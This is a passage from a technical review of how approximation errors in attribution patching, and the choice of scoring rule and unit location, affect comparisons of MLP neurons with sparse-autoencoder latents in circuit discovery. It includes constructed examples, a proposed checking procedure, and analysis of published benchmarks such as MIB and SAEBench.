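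The second-order errors don't have a fixed total. Let $d_u$ be the direction in which unit $u$ moves the vector. The quadratic errors of the isolated effects add up to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_u \delta_u^2\, d_u^{\mathsf T} H\, d_u,$$

which leaves out the interactions between units. Let $q$ be the quadratic error for patching the whole vector. The sum then depends on how the units divide the change:

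| How the units divide the change | Sum of isolated quadratic errors |
|---|---|
| One unit makes the whole change | $q$ |
| 100 units each make 1% of it, all in the same direction | $q/100$ |
| Perpendicular units, with equal curvature in every direction | $q$ |
| Two units on the same line, making 3 and −2 times the change | $13q$ |

Using more units therefore reduces the error when the units push in the same direction, but units that largely cancel one another can have larger errors than a single unit that makes the net change.

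### A constructed example

Suppose the metric depends on a single quantity $s$, which a patch moves from 0 to 1:

$$M = s - 0.4s^2.$$

The slope at the start is 1. In the latent basis, a single latent makes the whole change in $s$, while in the neuron basis, 100 neurons each change $s$ by 0.01.

| | Latent | Each neuron | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.0 | 0.0100 | 1.0 |
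| Exact patching, one unit at a time | 0.6 | 0.00996 | 0.996 |
| Exact patching, all units together | 0.6 | – | 0.6 |

Attribution patching overestimates the latent's exact effect by 67% and each neuron's by only 0.4%. A researcher checking units one at a time would correctly conclude that it estimates isolated effects well for neurons and badly for latents. But the neurons' exact effects add up to 0.996, while patching all the neurons together changes the metric by only 0.6. Each neuron was tested at the start of the curve, where it is steepest, so their individual effects don't reflect the flattening further along. Syed and colleagues found curves that bend this way for edges in a small transformer.

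If $Q$ is the total score, the gap under attribution patching is zero. Under exact patching of individual units, the gap is 0.6 − 0.996, or −0.396, so the bias is 0.396. Under joint patching, both bases have an effect of 0.6 and the bias is zero. Whether the estimate appears biased therefore depends on which exact test is used.

The same problem can change which units a researcher selects. Suppose $M$ also depends linearly on a second quantity $u$, so that $M = s - 0.4s^2 + u$. One latent moves $u$ by 0.8, and another 100 neurons move it by 0.008 each, for the same total. The researcher can keep one latent or 100 neurons.

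| Scoring method | Latent kept | Its effect | Neurons kept | Their joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | $s$ | 0.6 | $s$ | 0.6 |
| Exact patching, one unit at a time | $u$ | 0.8 | $s$ | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients, all units moving together | $u$ | 0.8 | $u$ | 0.8 |

Exact patching corrects the choice of latent but not the choice of neurons, because each $s$ neuron still has a larger isolated effect (0.00996) than each $u$ neuron (0.008). Latents now look better by 0.2, although the best choice in each basis has the same effect. Integrated gradients assigns each $s$ neuron 0.006, an equal share of their joint effect, and so correctly selects the $u$ neurons.

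Zhang and Wang point out that interactions between units affect the metrics for whole circuits but not the ranking of individual units. That is true by definition if units are ranked by their isolated effects. The example shows that even a perfectly accurate ranking of this kind can select the wrong circuit.

### When the result would reverse

When patching runs in the other direction, with $s$ moving from 1 to 0, attribution patching underestimates the latent's effect instead of overestimating it. The starting slope is only 0.2, so the estimate is −0.2, while the exact effect is −0.6. Each neuron has an estimated effect of −0.00200 and an exact effect of −0.00204. The neurons' isolated effects therefore add up to only −0.204, which is too small, whereas in the first direction they add up to too much. Attribution patching would also underestimate the latent's effect when $s$ moves from 0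 to 1 if the curve bent upwards.

The two bases can also swap roles. An SAE may split one concept across many latents, while a single neuron may have a large effect. Arora and colleagues found such a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Scaling this neuron between zero and twice its normal activation could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. If one neuron makes a large change that is spread across many latents in the SAE, the neuron is likely to have the larger approximation error.

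Opposing neurons are another exception. Suppose one neuron moves $s$ by 3 and another moves it by −2, for the same net change of 1. Attribution patching scores them 3.0 and −2.0, but their exact effects are −0.6 and −3.6. The first score has the wrong sign, and both errors are larger than the latent's error of 0.4. Which case is typical depends on the patch steps in real models, and none of the accuracy tests described earlier measured those steps in both bases on the same prompts.

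### Selecting units or reporting scores

When a study uses the estimate only to select units, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do, approximation errors can change which units are in the circuit, but they don't affect how accurately the study measures the circuit's faithfulness.

This makes positive results more reliable than negative ones. If 200 selected neurons reach a faithfulness of 0.9, then 200 neurons are enough to reach it, but if they reach only 0.4, a better set of 200 may exist. Selection errors can therefore make a basis look less efficient than it is, but not more efficient. The bias in favour of latents is the faithfulness lost by selecting the wrong neurons minus the faithfulness lost by selecting the wrong latents. Arora and colleagues closed a remaining gap between neurons and latents by changing only the scoring method, so selection errors can matter in practice.

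How a study sets the circuit's size also matters. Marks et al. and Arora et al. keep every unit whose score exceeds a threshold, and vary the threshold to get circuits of different sizes. This is fine if they compare circuits with the same number of units, but comparing the two bases at the same threshold would be misleading. In the constructed example, a threshold of 0.1 would keep the latent and discard all 100 neurons, even though the neurons together have the same effect as the latent.

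Other results depend on the size of the scores as well as their ranking. In their study of state capitals, Arora and colleagues keep neurons whose scores are at least 0.5% of the output metric, which leaves 257 neurons for the question about Dallas. If all the scores were 30% too high, the count would be too high even though the ranking would be perfect. They also test groups of these neurons by intervention, but that doesn't correct the count.

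Marks and colleagues noticed that the reconstruction error terms tended to account for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits from better SAEs. They suggest that this share could become a measure of SAE quality. Approximation errors would affect this measure directly, because an error term can have a much longer patch step than a latent. Patching the error terms exactly would help, but the separate effects of the error terms and the latents still might not add up to their joint effect.

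### How particular errors affect each kind of study

A false negative can make a basis look less concentrated than it is in a study that uses faithfulness curves, but more concentrated than it is in a study that reports shares of the total score. Suppose three units have additive effects of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the estimate for the second is zero. The two highest-scoring units then account for 70% of the effect instead of the possible 80%, which lowers the faithfulness curve at that point. But the scores now add up to only 0.7, so the first unit appears to account for 71% of the total instead of 50%.

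The consequences also depend on how many units share the effect. Suppose the estimate misses 5% of important units at random. A behaviour that depends equally on 1,000 neurons loses about 5% of its effect almost every time. One that depends equally on 10 latents has a 60% chance of losing nothing and a 40% chance of losing at least 10%. The average loss is the same, but it would vary more between tasks for latents, so a comparison on one or two tasks could favour either basis by chance.

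Errors that share a sign have little effect on a signed ranking, but in a total they add up as the number of units grows. In the earlier example, an error of 0.0001 per neuron added up to 1.4 over one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The same error per unit adds up to less than 0.01 over 64 latents. Similar errors per unit can therefore produce different total errors, but this doesn't show that totals are more accurate for latents, because the error per latent could be larger.

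These errors can remain after averaging over prompts. Zhang and colleagues averaged the effects of attention heads over 100 prompts in two Qwen models. The net error across the heads was 81 to 96% of the sum of the absolute errors, so most of the remaining error had the same sign. Averaging or adding absolute scores creates a similar problem even when the errors have random signs, because any error gives a positive score to a unit with no effect.

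Reading neurons before the activation function affects only the neuron estimates, since researchers normally patch latents after the encoder has selected them. Neurons that switch on between the prompts can become false negatives, so the neuron circuit needs more units and latents look better. In a study that reports scores, the direction of the bias is less predictable, because the estimate is too low for some neurons and too high for others.

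A researcher can test for this mistake by adding up the scores in each basis on each prompt, including the error term, and comparing the totals. A difference larger than rounding error means the scores don't describe the same change. Pre-activation scores usually don't add up to $\nabla_x M\cdot\Delta x$, because they replace the actual change in each neuron's output with a straight-line prediction. The test requires an SAE that reads the MLP's output directly, with no normalisation in between. It takes no extra passes through the model, but it can't detect curvature, which doesn't change the first-order totals.

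### Exact patching is more affordable for latents

Most latents are zero on both prompts and need no patch. Kramár and colleagues cite SAEs with 10 to 20 active latents per token for a layer of 500 neurons, which leaves 20 to 50 times fewer units to patch. For a pair of prompts, a TopK SAE that keeps $k$ latents has at most $2k$ latents to test at each position, which is 32 out of 32,768 for the Pythia-70M SAEs that Li studied.

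GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in total. Zhang and Wang's test of latents in this model covered about 50 per prompt in each of two layers. With an SAE on every layer and the same number of latents in each, the costs of exact patching at one token position would be:

| | Per prompt pair | For 50 prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 36,864 forward passes | 1,843,200 |
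| 50 latents in each of 12 layers | 600 | 30,000 |
| Neurons in one layer | 3,072 | 153,600 |

Some SAEs could require testing more latents, but even 200 per layer would take only 2,400 passes per prompt pair.

With 600 passes per prompt pair, a researcher could patch every relevant latent exactly but only 1.6% of the neurons. The gradient estimate would then cause no false negatives among the latents, but the researcher would still miss neurons with misleadingly low scores. Using the same amount of compute for each basis would therefore favour latents when the exact effects are used to select a circuit.

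Checking the same percentage of units in each basis doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the errors may be concentrated in a few units in one basis and spread over thousands in the other. A cleaner comparison uses attribution patching alone for both bases, or exact patching for both on a part of the model small enough to test completely. If a study does verify one basis more thoroughly, it should report the results before and after verification so readers can see how much of the difference between the bases came from the extra checks.

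The size of the test matters even more in larger models. Zhang and colleagues needed 69 seconds per layer and prompt for agreement prompts in Gemma-2-9B. At that rate, patching every neuron in all 42 layers on 300 prompt pairs would take about 10 days, while patching a single layer on 20 prompt pairs would take 23 minutes.

### How to check a comparison

A researcher can estimate the bias for one layer without patching every neuron on every prompt:

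1. **Match the two bases.** Choose an MLP with an SAE on its output. Use the same prompts, token positions, output metric and patching direction for both bases, and read the neurons after the activation function (or after the product in a gated MLP).
2. **Compute the estimates.** Score every neuron, every latent and the reconstruction error term, and compare the totals on each prompt.
3. **Patch a sample exactly.** Divide the units in each basis into groups by the size of their estimated scores. Patch all the units with the highest scores and a random sample from each lower group. If few latents have a nonzero patch step, patch them all, but also record the result that the sampling plan alone would have given.
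4. **Compare the errors.** For each group, record the typical size and sign of the error and the number of units with large exact effects. Weight the sampled units by the size of their group.
5. **Correct the scores.** Use the exact effect for each patched unit, and estimate the error for the rest from the sample.
6. **Repeat the comparison.** Select circuits of the same sizes with the corrected scores, then measure their faithfulness on held-out prompts.

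A researcher can estimate the bias by subtracting the gap after correction from the gap before it, and could resample the prompts to see how much this estimate varies. If the gap falls from 0.25 to 0.05 and stays near 0.05 across resamples, approximation error accounts for most of the original difference. If it falls only to 0.23, there is little evidence of bias, although the check could still have missed important neurons.

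The number of exact patches needed depends on their purpose. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-9B, 32 or 64 exact patches were enough to estimate the typical error of the unmeasured neurons, and 128 brought no consistent improvement. One of their theorems implies that, with 64 patches, the sample median has at least an 89% chance of falling between the 35th and 65th percentiles of all the errors. A sample of that size is enough for a median correction, but not for finding rare false negatives.

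Suppose the lowest group contains 10,000 neurons and a random sample of 300 includes none with a large effect. The 95% upper limit on the share of such neurons is about 1%, so as many as 100 could remain in the group. Kramár and colleagues' random-subset test can help because it bounds the effect of every unmeasured neuron.

Adding one constant to all the unmeasured scores, as Guided-AP does, leaves their signed order unchanged. A different correction for each group can change the order, but it can't identify a false negative, because neurons with the same estimate get the same correction. To find an important neuron with a low score, a researcher has to patch it exactly or use information that the original estimate doesn't contain.

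Each neuron's error on other prompts is one source of such information. A researcher could patch every neuron in the layer on 20 prompt pairs, calculate each neuron's average error, and add it to that neuron's average score on the remaining pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar correction for attention heads. It reduced the error of average effects by 75 to 79% on factual completion, but increased it by 52% on indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They had measured mainly heads with large estimates, so the measured errors may have been unrepresentative. Patching every neuron would avoid that problem, but the correction would still work only if the errors recur across prompts, so it needs its own test on held-out pairs.

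Selecting neurons by their exact isolated effects can also give the wrong ones, so the researcher should repeat step 6 with integrated gradients over the whole sublayer. In the constructed example with $s$ and $u$, this would raise the neuron circuit's effect from 0.6 to 0.8 and close the gap that exact patching created. It would also be worthwhile to run the check on both an early and a middle layer, because attribution patching has tended to be least accurate for early units.

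## Published comparisons and the estimates behind them

The best-known comparisons of neurons with latents relied on alternatives to plain attribution patching, so the error figures for the plain estimate apply to them only indirectly. Marks and colleagues scored units with integrated gradients, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the comparison with RelP, and Arora and colleagues used both methods. All three studies used the scores only to select circuits.

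### Latents against output coordinates

Marks and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Their sentences range from simple ones ("The parents") to ones with a distracting noun ("The secretaries near the cars"). They scored both neurons and sparse-autoencoder latents with ten-step integrated gradients.

On held-out sentences, fewer than 100 units from the latent basis preserved most of the model's behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half. With 100 units each, the latent circuits therefore had a faithfulness above 0.5 and the neuron circuits were below it. These figures are averages over four sentence types, but a circuit of 86 units for agreement across a relative clause had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

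The completeness test also favoured latents. Ablating a few of them eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with every reconstruction error term left intact. Hundreds of neurons had to be ablated to produce the same effect.

That result is more reliable than the faithfulness curve, which counts each error term as one unit even though it is a vector of 512 numbers. When Marks and colleagues removed all the error terms, the latent circuits could no longer reach high faithfulness. Removing the residual-stream error terms caused most of the drop in faithfulness, and removing only the attention and MLP error terms had a smaller effect.

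Approximation error seems unlikely to have produced a 15-fold gap. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP on three of the four sentence types, with the same model and SAEs. They also found that about 100 latents explained most of the behaviour, while explaining half of it took roughly 1,500 neurons. RelP and integrated gradients make different errors, so if approximation error caused the gap, both methods must have missed a much smaller neuron circuit. That remains possible, because the check of integrated gradients against exact patches covered latents and error terms but not neurons.

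The choice of unit is a better explanation. Marks and colleagues use "neurons" to mean coordinates of the output vectors that their SAEs read, not the MLP's hidden neurons. Suppose a single hidden neuron carries the whole effect and writes to all 512 output coordinates with equal strength. If the rest of the network reads exactly that direction, each coordinate carries 1/512 of the effect. Even with perfect attribution scores, preserving 90% of the effect would take 461 output coordinates, but only one hidden neuron, or one latent whose decoder direction matches.

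### Neurons at the hidden layer

Arora and colleagues ran the same benchmark on Llama-3.1-8B, with 40 held-out pairs for each sentence type. They tested the MLPs' hidden neurons alongside the coordinates of the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream. For the latents, they used public SAEs at the same three locations.

With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. This closed much of the gap with latents, although neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits. RelP closed the remaining gap, with about 200 neurons giving nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is a tiny fraction of the 458,752 hidden neurons Llama-3.1-8B has at each token position.

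Arora and colleagues think hidden neurons do better because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which encourages the model to align its features with individual neurons. Nothing comparable favours the MLP's output coordinates. The scores fit this explanation. Hidden neurons' scores are more extreme and come from layers throughout the model, while the highest-scoring output coordinates are concentrated in the last two layers.

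The result also held when they scored each neuron against zero instead of its value on a paired sentence. Hidden neurons still gave considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives, even with integrated gradients. The results are a little weaker in Gemma 2, where Arora and colleagues describe hidden neurons as approaching the latents' performance in the 2B model and remaining competitive with it in the 9B model.

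Approximation error can't undermine the finding that 200 neurons are enough, but the claim that neurons are *as sparse as* latents is more vulnerable to it. RelP improved the latent circuits only slightly for SAEs on MLP outputs and not at all for SAEs on the residual stream. A scoring rule better suited to latents might find smaller latent circuits, which could make latents look sparser than neurons again.

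### What changed the verdict

| Study | Model | Where the neurons or coordinates are | Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | Integrated gradients | About 1,500 for half the behaviour; fewer than 100 latents for most of it |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Same set-up | RelP | About the same |
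| Arora and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | MLP output | Integrated gradients | About 100 times as many as hidden neurons |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | MLP hidden layer | Integrated gradients | Somewhat more than latents |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | MLP hidden layer | RelP | About 200, similar to latents |

Most of the change came from reading neurons at the MLP's hidden layer instead of its output, which reduced circuit size about 100-fold with the same model, task and scoring rule. The hidden layer also has 3.5 times as many units to choose from (14,336 per layer instead of 4,096), but a larger pool doesn't by itself make a small circuit work.

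The scoring rule accounts for the rest of the change within Llama. Arora and colleagues plot this effect as curves without giving a ratio, but it must be much smaller than 100-fold because the hidden neurons were already close to the latents. In Pythia-70M, the large gap remained when the rule changed without a move to the hidden layer.

RelP gave better circuits, but this doesn't establish that approximation error caused the deficit under integrated gradients, because Arora and colleagues didn't compare either set of scores with exact patches of single neurons. RelP's scores might have been closer to the isolated effects, or further from them and still better for choosing neurons that work together. Arora and colleagues also used the MIB benchmark to compare the rules on circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs in Llama. RelP's average distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.08,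 the same as for plain attribution patching, so RelP isn't better for every kind of unit.

The two versions of RelP also treat attention weights differently in the backward pass. Arora and colleagues hold the weights constant, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use the weights' ordinary derivatives in their experiments. This is another reason not to treat the table as a controlled experiment.

The treatment of reconstruction error did not obviously contribute to the change, because Arora and colleagues followed the default of Marks and colleagues and included error terms in the latent circuits. The error terms could still affect the comparison between the two bases. Each one in Llama has 4,096 coordinates but counts as one unit, which probably gives the latents an advantage. The neurons caught up anyway, but without a run that excludes the error terms, nobody can say whether they would have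 outperformed the latents.

The move from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B also changed the SAEs' selection rules and widths, and which parts of the model the circuits cover. Marks and colleagues ablated units in the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream together. Arora and colleagues tested one kind of activation at a time, so the attention heads can still carry information when the circuit consists of MLP neurons. The 200 neurons in Llama therefore can't be compared with the 1,500 in Pythia. Testing hidden neurons on the original Pythia benchmark, with both scoring rules, would separate these effects.

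### Small circuits and readable circuits

The best case for latents begins with the completeness result in Pythia-70M, where removing a handful of them disabled the behaviour. Crowdworkers also rated latents significantly more interpretable than output coordinates, and Marks and colleagues used the interpretable circuits to repair a biased classifier.

They trained the classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so that it learned to rely on gender. They then ablated either 55 latents or 55 output coordinates, chosen for their effect on predicting gender.

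| | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 output coordinates ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| 55 latents ablated | 88.5% | 54.3% |
| 55 latents ablated, chosen by a person | 88.5% | 54.0% |

The latents did better at an equal number of units, and a person who chose among them by reading them did about as well as a method with access to labelled data. Marks and colleagues abandoned the attempt to have a person choose output coordinates because almost none were interpretable. Approximation error could have worsened the choice of coordinates, but even with accurate scores the experiment would be weak evidence against hidden neurons, because the baseline again leaves them out.

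The case for neurons is that early comparisons put them at a disadvantage. Those comparisons used coordinates that nothing leads the model to use individually, and scored them with a rule that gave worse circuits than RelP later did. When Arora and colleagues changed both the coordinates and the scoring rule, neurons matched latents without SAE training or an uninterpretable error term.

Even when circuits of neurons are as small as circuits of latents, the neurons aren't necessarily as easy to understand. In Llama's agreement circuits, one neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages, which clearly fits the task. Another has positive values at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative values on plural forms in other languages. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

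### Transcoders

A latent on an MLP's output usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) argues that tracing such a latent back through the MLP gives either an unmanageably large circuit or one that confuses what is true of a single input with what is true in general. Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the whole MLP.

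Neurons are an obvious baseline for this kind of circuit, but the comparison needs to use the same attribution rule for both. According to Arora and colleagues, Ameisen and colleagues selected neurons by how active they were instead of running their gradient-based tracing on them. They compared these neurons with their cross-layer transcoders, which reconstruct the outputs of several later MLPs at once.

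A neuron's activation is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5.0 and a gradient of 0.01, and another has an activation of 1.0 and a gradient of 0.5. Multiplying the two gives estimated contributions of 0.05 and 0.5, but an activation threshold of 2.0 would keep the first neuron and discard the second. A better selection rule could therefore shrink the neuron circuit considerably. The gradient's approximation error matters little here because the neuron baseline did not use the gradient.

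Arora and colleagues tried to reproduce one of the transcoder results with neurons. They hand-picked 23 of the 257 neurons in their circuit for the Dallas question, and these fell into the same six groups that the earlier transcoder study had described, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of a whole group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Because these are real interventions, they confirm that the groups matter regardless of errors in the scores. But the transcoder study used a different model, so the circuit sizes can't be compared.

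### Learned masks in the MIB benchmark

The causal-variable track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark depends much less on gradient estimates of single units. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) start from a hypothesis about an intermediate quantity that the model computes, such as whether to carry a one when adding two numbers. The sum 17 + 25 requires a carry and 30 + 47 does not. If a set of units represents the carry, copying their values from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

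They choose the units by training a mask that selects which ones to copy. Training uses gradients, but it repeatedly adjusts the whole set based on the results of actual interventions, so no unit's selection depends on a single linear estimate of its isolated effect. The final test copies all the selected units at once and measures the effect directly. The table gives the percentage of interventions that produced the predicted answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

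| Quantity | Model | Residual-stream coordinates | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, science questions | Gemma-2-2B | 82 (99) | 70 (89) |
| Position of the answer, science questions | Gemma-2-2B | 63 (80) | 54 (70) |
| Answer letter, science questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 85 (100) | 74 (94) |
| Position of the answer, science questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 69 (82) | 55 (67) |
| Carried one, addition | Gemma-2-2B | 33 (43) | 32 (44) |
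| Carried one, addition | Llama-3.1-8B | 47 (58) | 38 (55) |

The coordinates have the higher average in every row, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than what they call neurons. Errors in attribution patching can't explain this result, because Mueller and colleagues didn't use attribution patching here. Mask training may still fail to find the best set in either basis.

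The result is compatible with the finding by Marks and colleagues that coordinates of this kind needed far larger circuits, because the two tests measure different things. The MIB score doesn't depend on how many units the mask selects, so a mask with 2,000 coordinates can beat one with 10 latents. The result shows that coordinates are at least as good as latents for swapping one quantity cleanly, but it doesn't show which basis needs fewer units. The test also didn't include hidden neurons.

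Neither basis is the best available for this purpose. Directions that Mueller and colleagues trained for each quantity averaged higher than the coordinates in five of the six rows. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports further substantial improvements from methods that use nonlinear functions.

### How SAEBench selects latents

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluates SAEs with eight kinds of test. Two select latents by their attribution to a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's activations) rather than to the model's output. In spurious correlation removal, the probe has learned an unwanted signal such as gender, and the test measures how much ablating a few latents restores its accuracy on profession. In targeted probe perturbation, ablating the latents for one class should lower the accuracy of that class's probe without affecting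 the other probes.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes the selection score. It combines the projection of a latent's decoder direction $v_i$ onto the probe's weight vector $p$ with the difference in the latent's average value between inputs with and without the concept. As a product, this is

$$s_i = (p\cdot v_i)\,(\bar f_i^{\,+}-\bar f_i^{\,-}).$$

The score $s_i$ is exact for one quantity, the drop in the gap between the probe's average output on the two groups of inputs when latent $i$ is set to zero. The probe computes $p\cdot x$ plus a constant, and zeroing the latent changes $x$ by $-f_i v_i$ if the reconstruction error term is held fixed, as Karvonen and colleagues do in these two tests. There is no network between the latent and the probe, so there is no curvature, and the effects of several latents add up.

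The benchmark's final scores are not linear, because they use accuracy. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines the score for spurious correlation removal from three accuracies: the biased probe's before ablation, the same probe's after ablation, and that of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the ablation recovers:

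$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}.$$

If the three accuracies are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, the score is 0.5. Accuracy changes only when an input crosses the probe's decision boundary. Suppose a probe's outputs on four inputs are 0.5, 0.5, 3.0 and 3.0, where anything above zero is correct, and two latents each contribute 0.4 to every output. Ablating either latent changes no classification, but ablating both lowers the first two outputs to −0.3 and halves the accuracy. The selection scores are exact here, but they don't directly measure what each latent contributes to accuracy.

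SAEBench's other tests do not use this kind of attribution. Sparse probing chooses the latents whose average values differ most between two classes, then trains a probe on them. RAVEL learns a mask and inserts the altered activations into the model, much as MIB does. Karvonen and colleagues leave out the error term for RAVEL because including it often lowered the scores slightly.

None of this establishes how latents compare with neurons, because the standard baseline in SAEBench is principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, and the benchmark's SAEs take the residual stream as input. The two probe tests also use only two datasets each, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

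The probe tests could still compare neurons with SAE latents without approximation error. With an SAE on an MLP's output, a researcher could replace the decoder direction $v_i$ in the selection score with a hidden neuron's output direction $w_j$. The scores would be exact and the same ablation test would apply in both bases. This comparison would measure how compactly each basis represents a concept, but not how much the model's own answer depends on that concept.

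### Exact patching in both bases

No published study appears to have used exact patching on individual neurons and individual SAE latents with the same prompts and compared the two bases. Zhang and Wang patched both neurons and latents in GPT-2 Small, but on different prompts. MIB applies exact joint interventions in two bases on the same task, but it compares latents with residual-stream coordinates instead of neurons and doesn't measure isolated effects.

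Even exact isolated effects can select poor circuits, as in the constructed example with $s$ and $u$. Mueller and colleagues found this in a small model they had trained to contain a known circuit. They measured how well each method's scores separated the connections inside the circuit from those outside it. Guessing would average 0.5 on this measure, plain attribution patching scored 0.73, and exact patching scored 0.28. They suggest that exact patching did worse because it was slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because it measures each connection alone when the circuit depends on many together.
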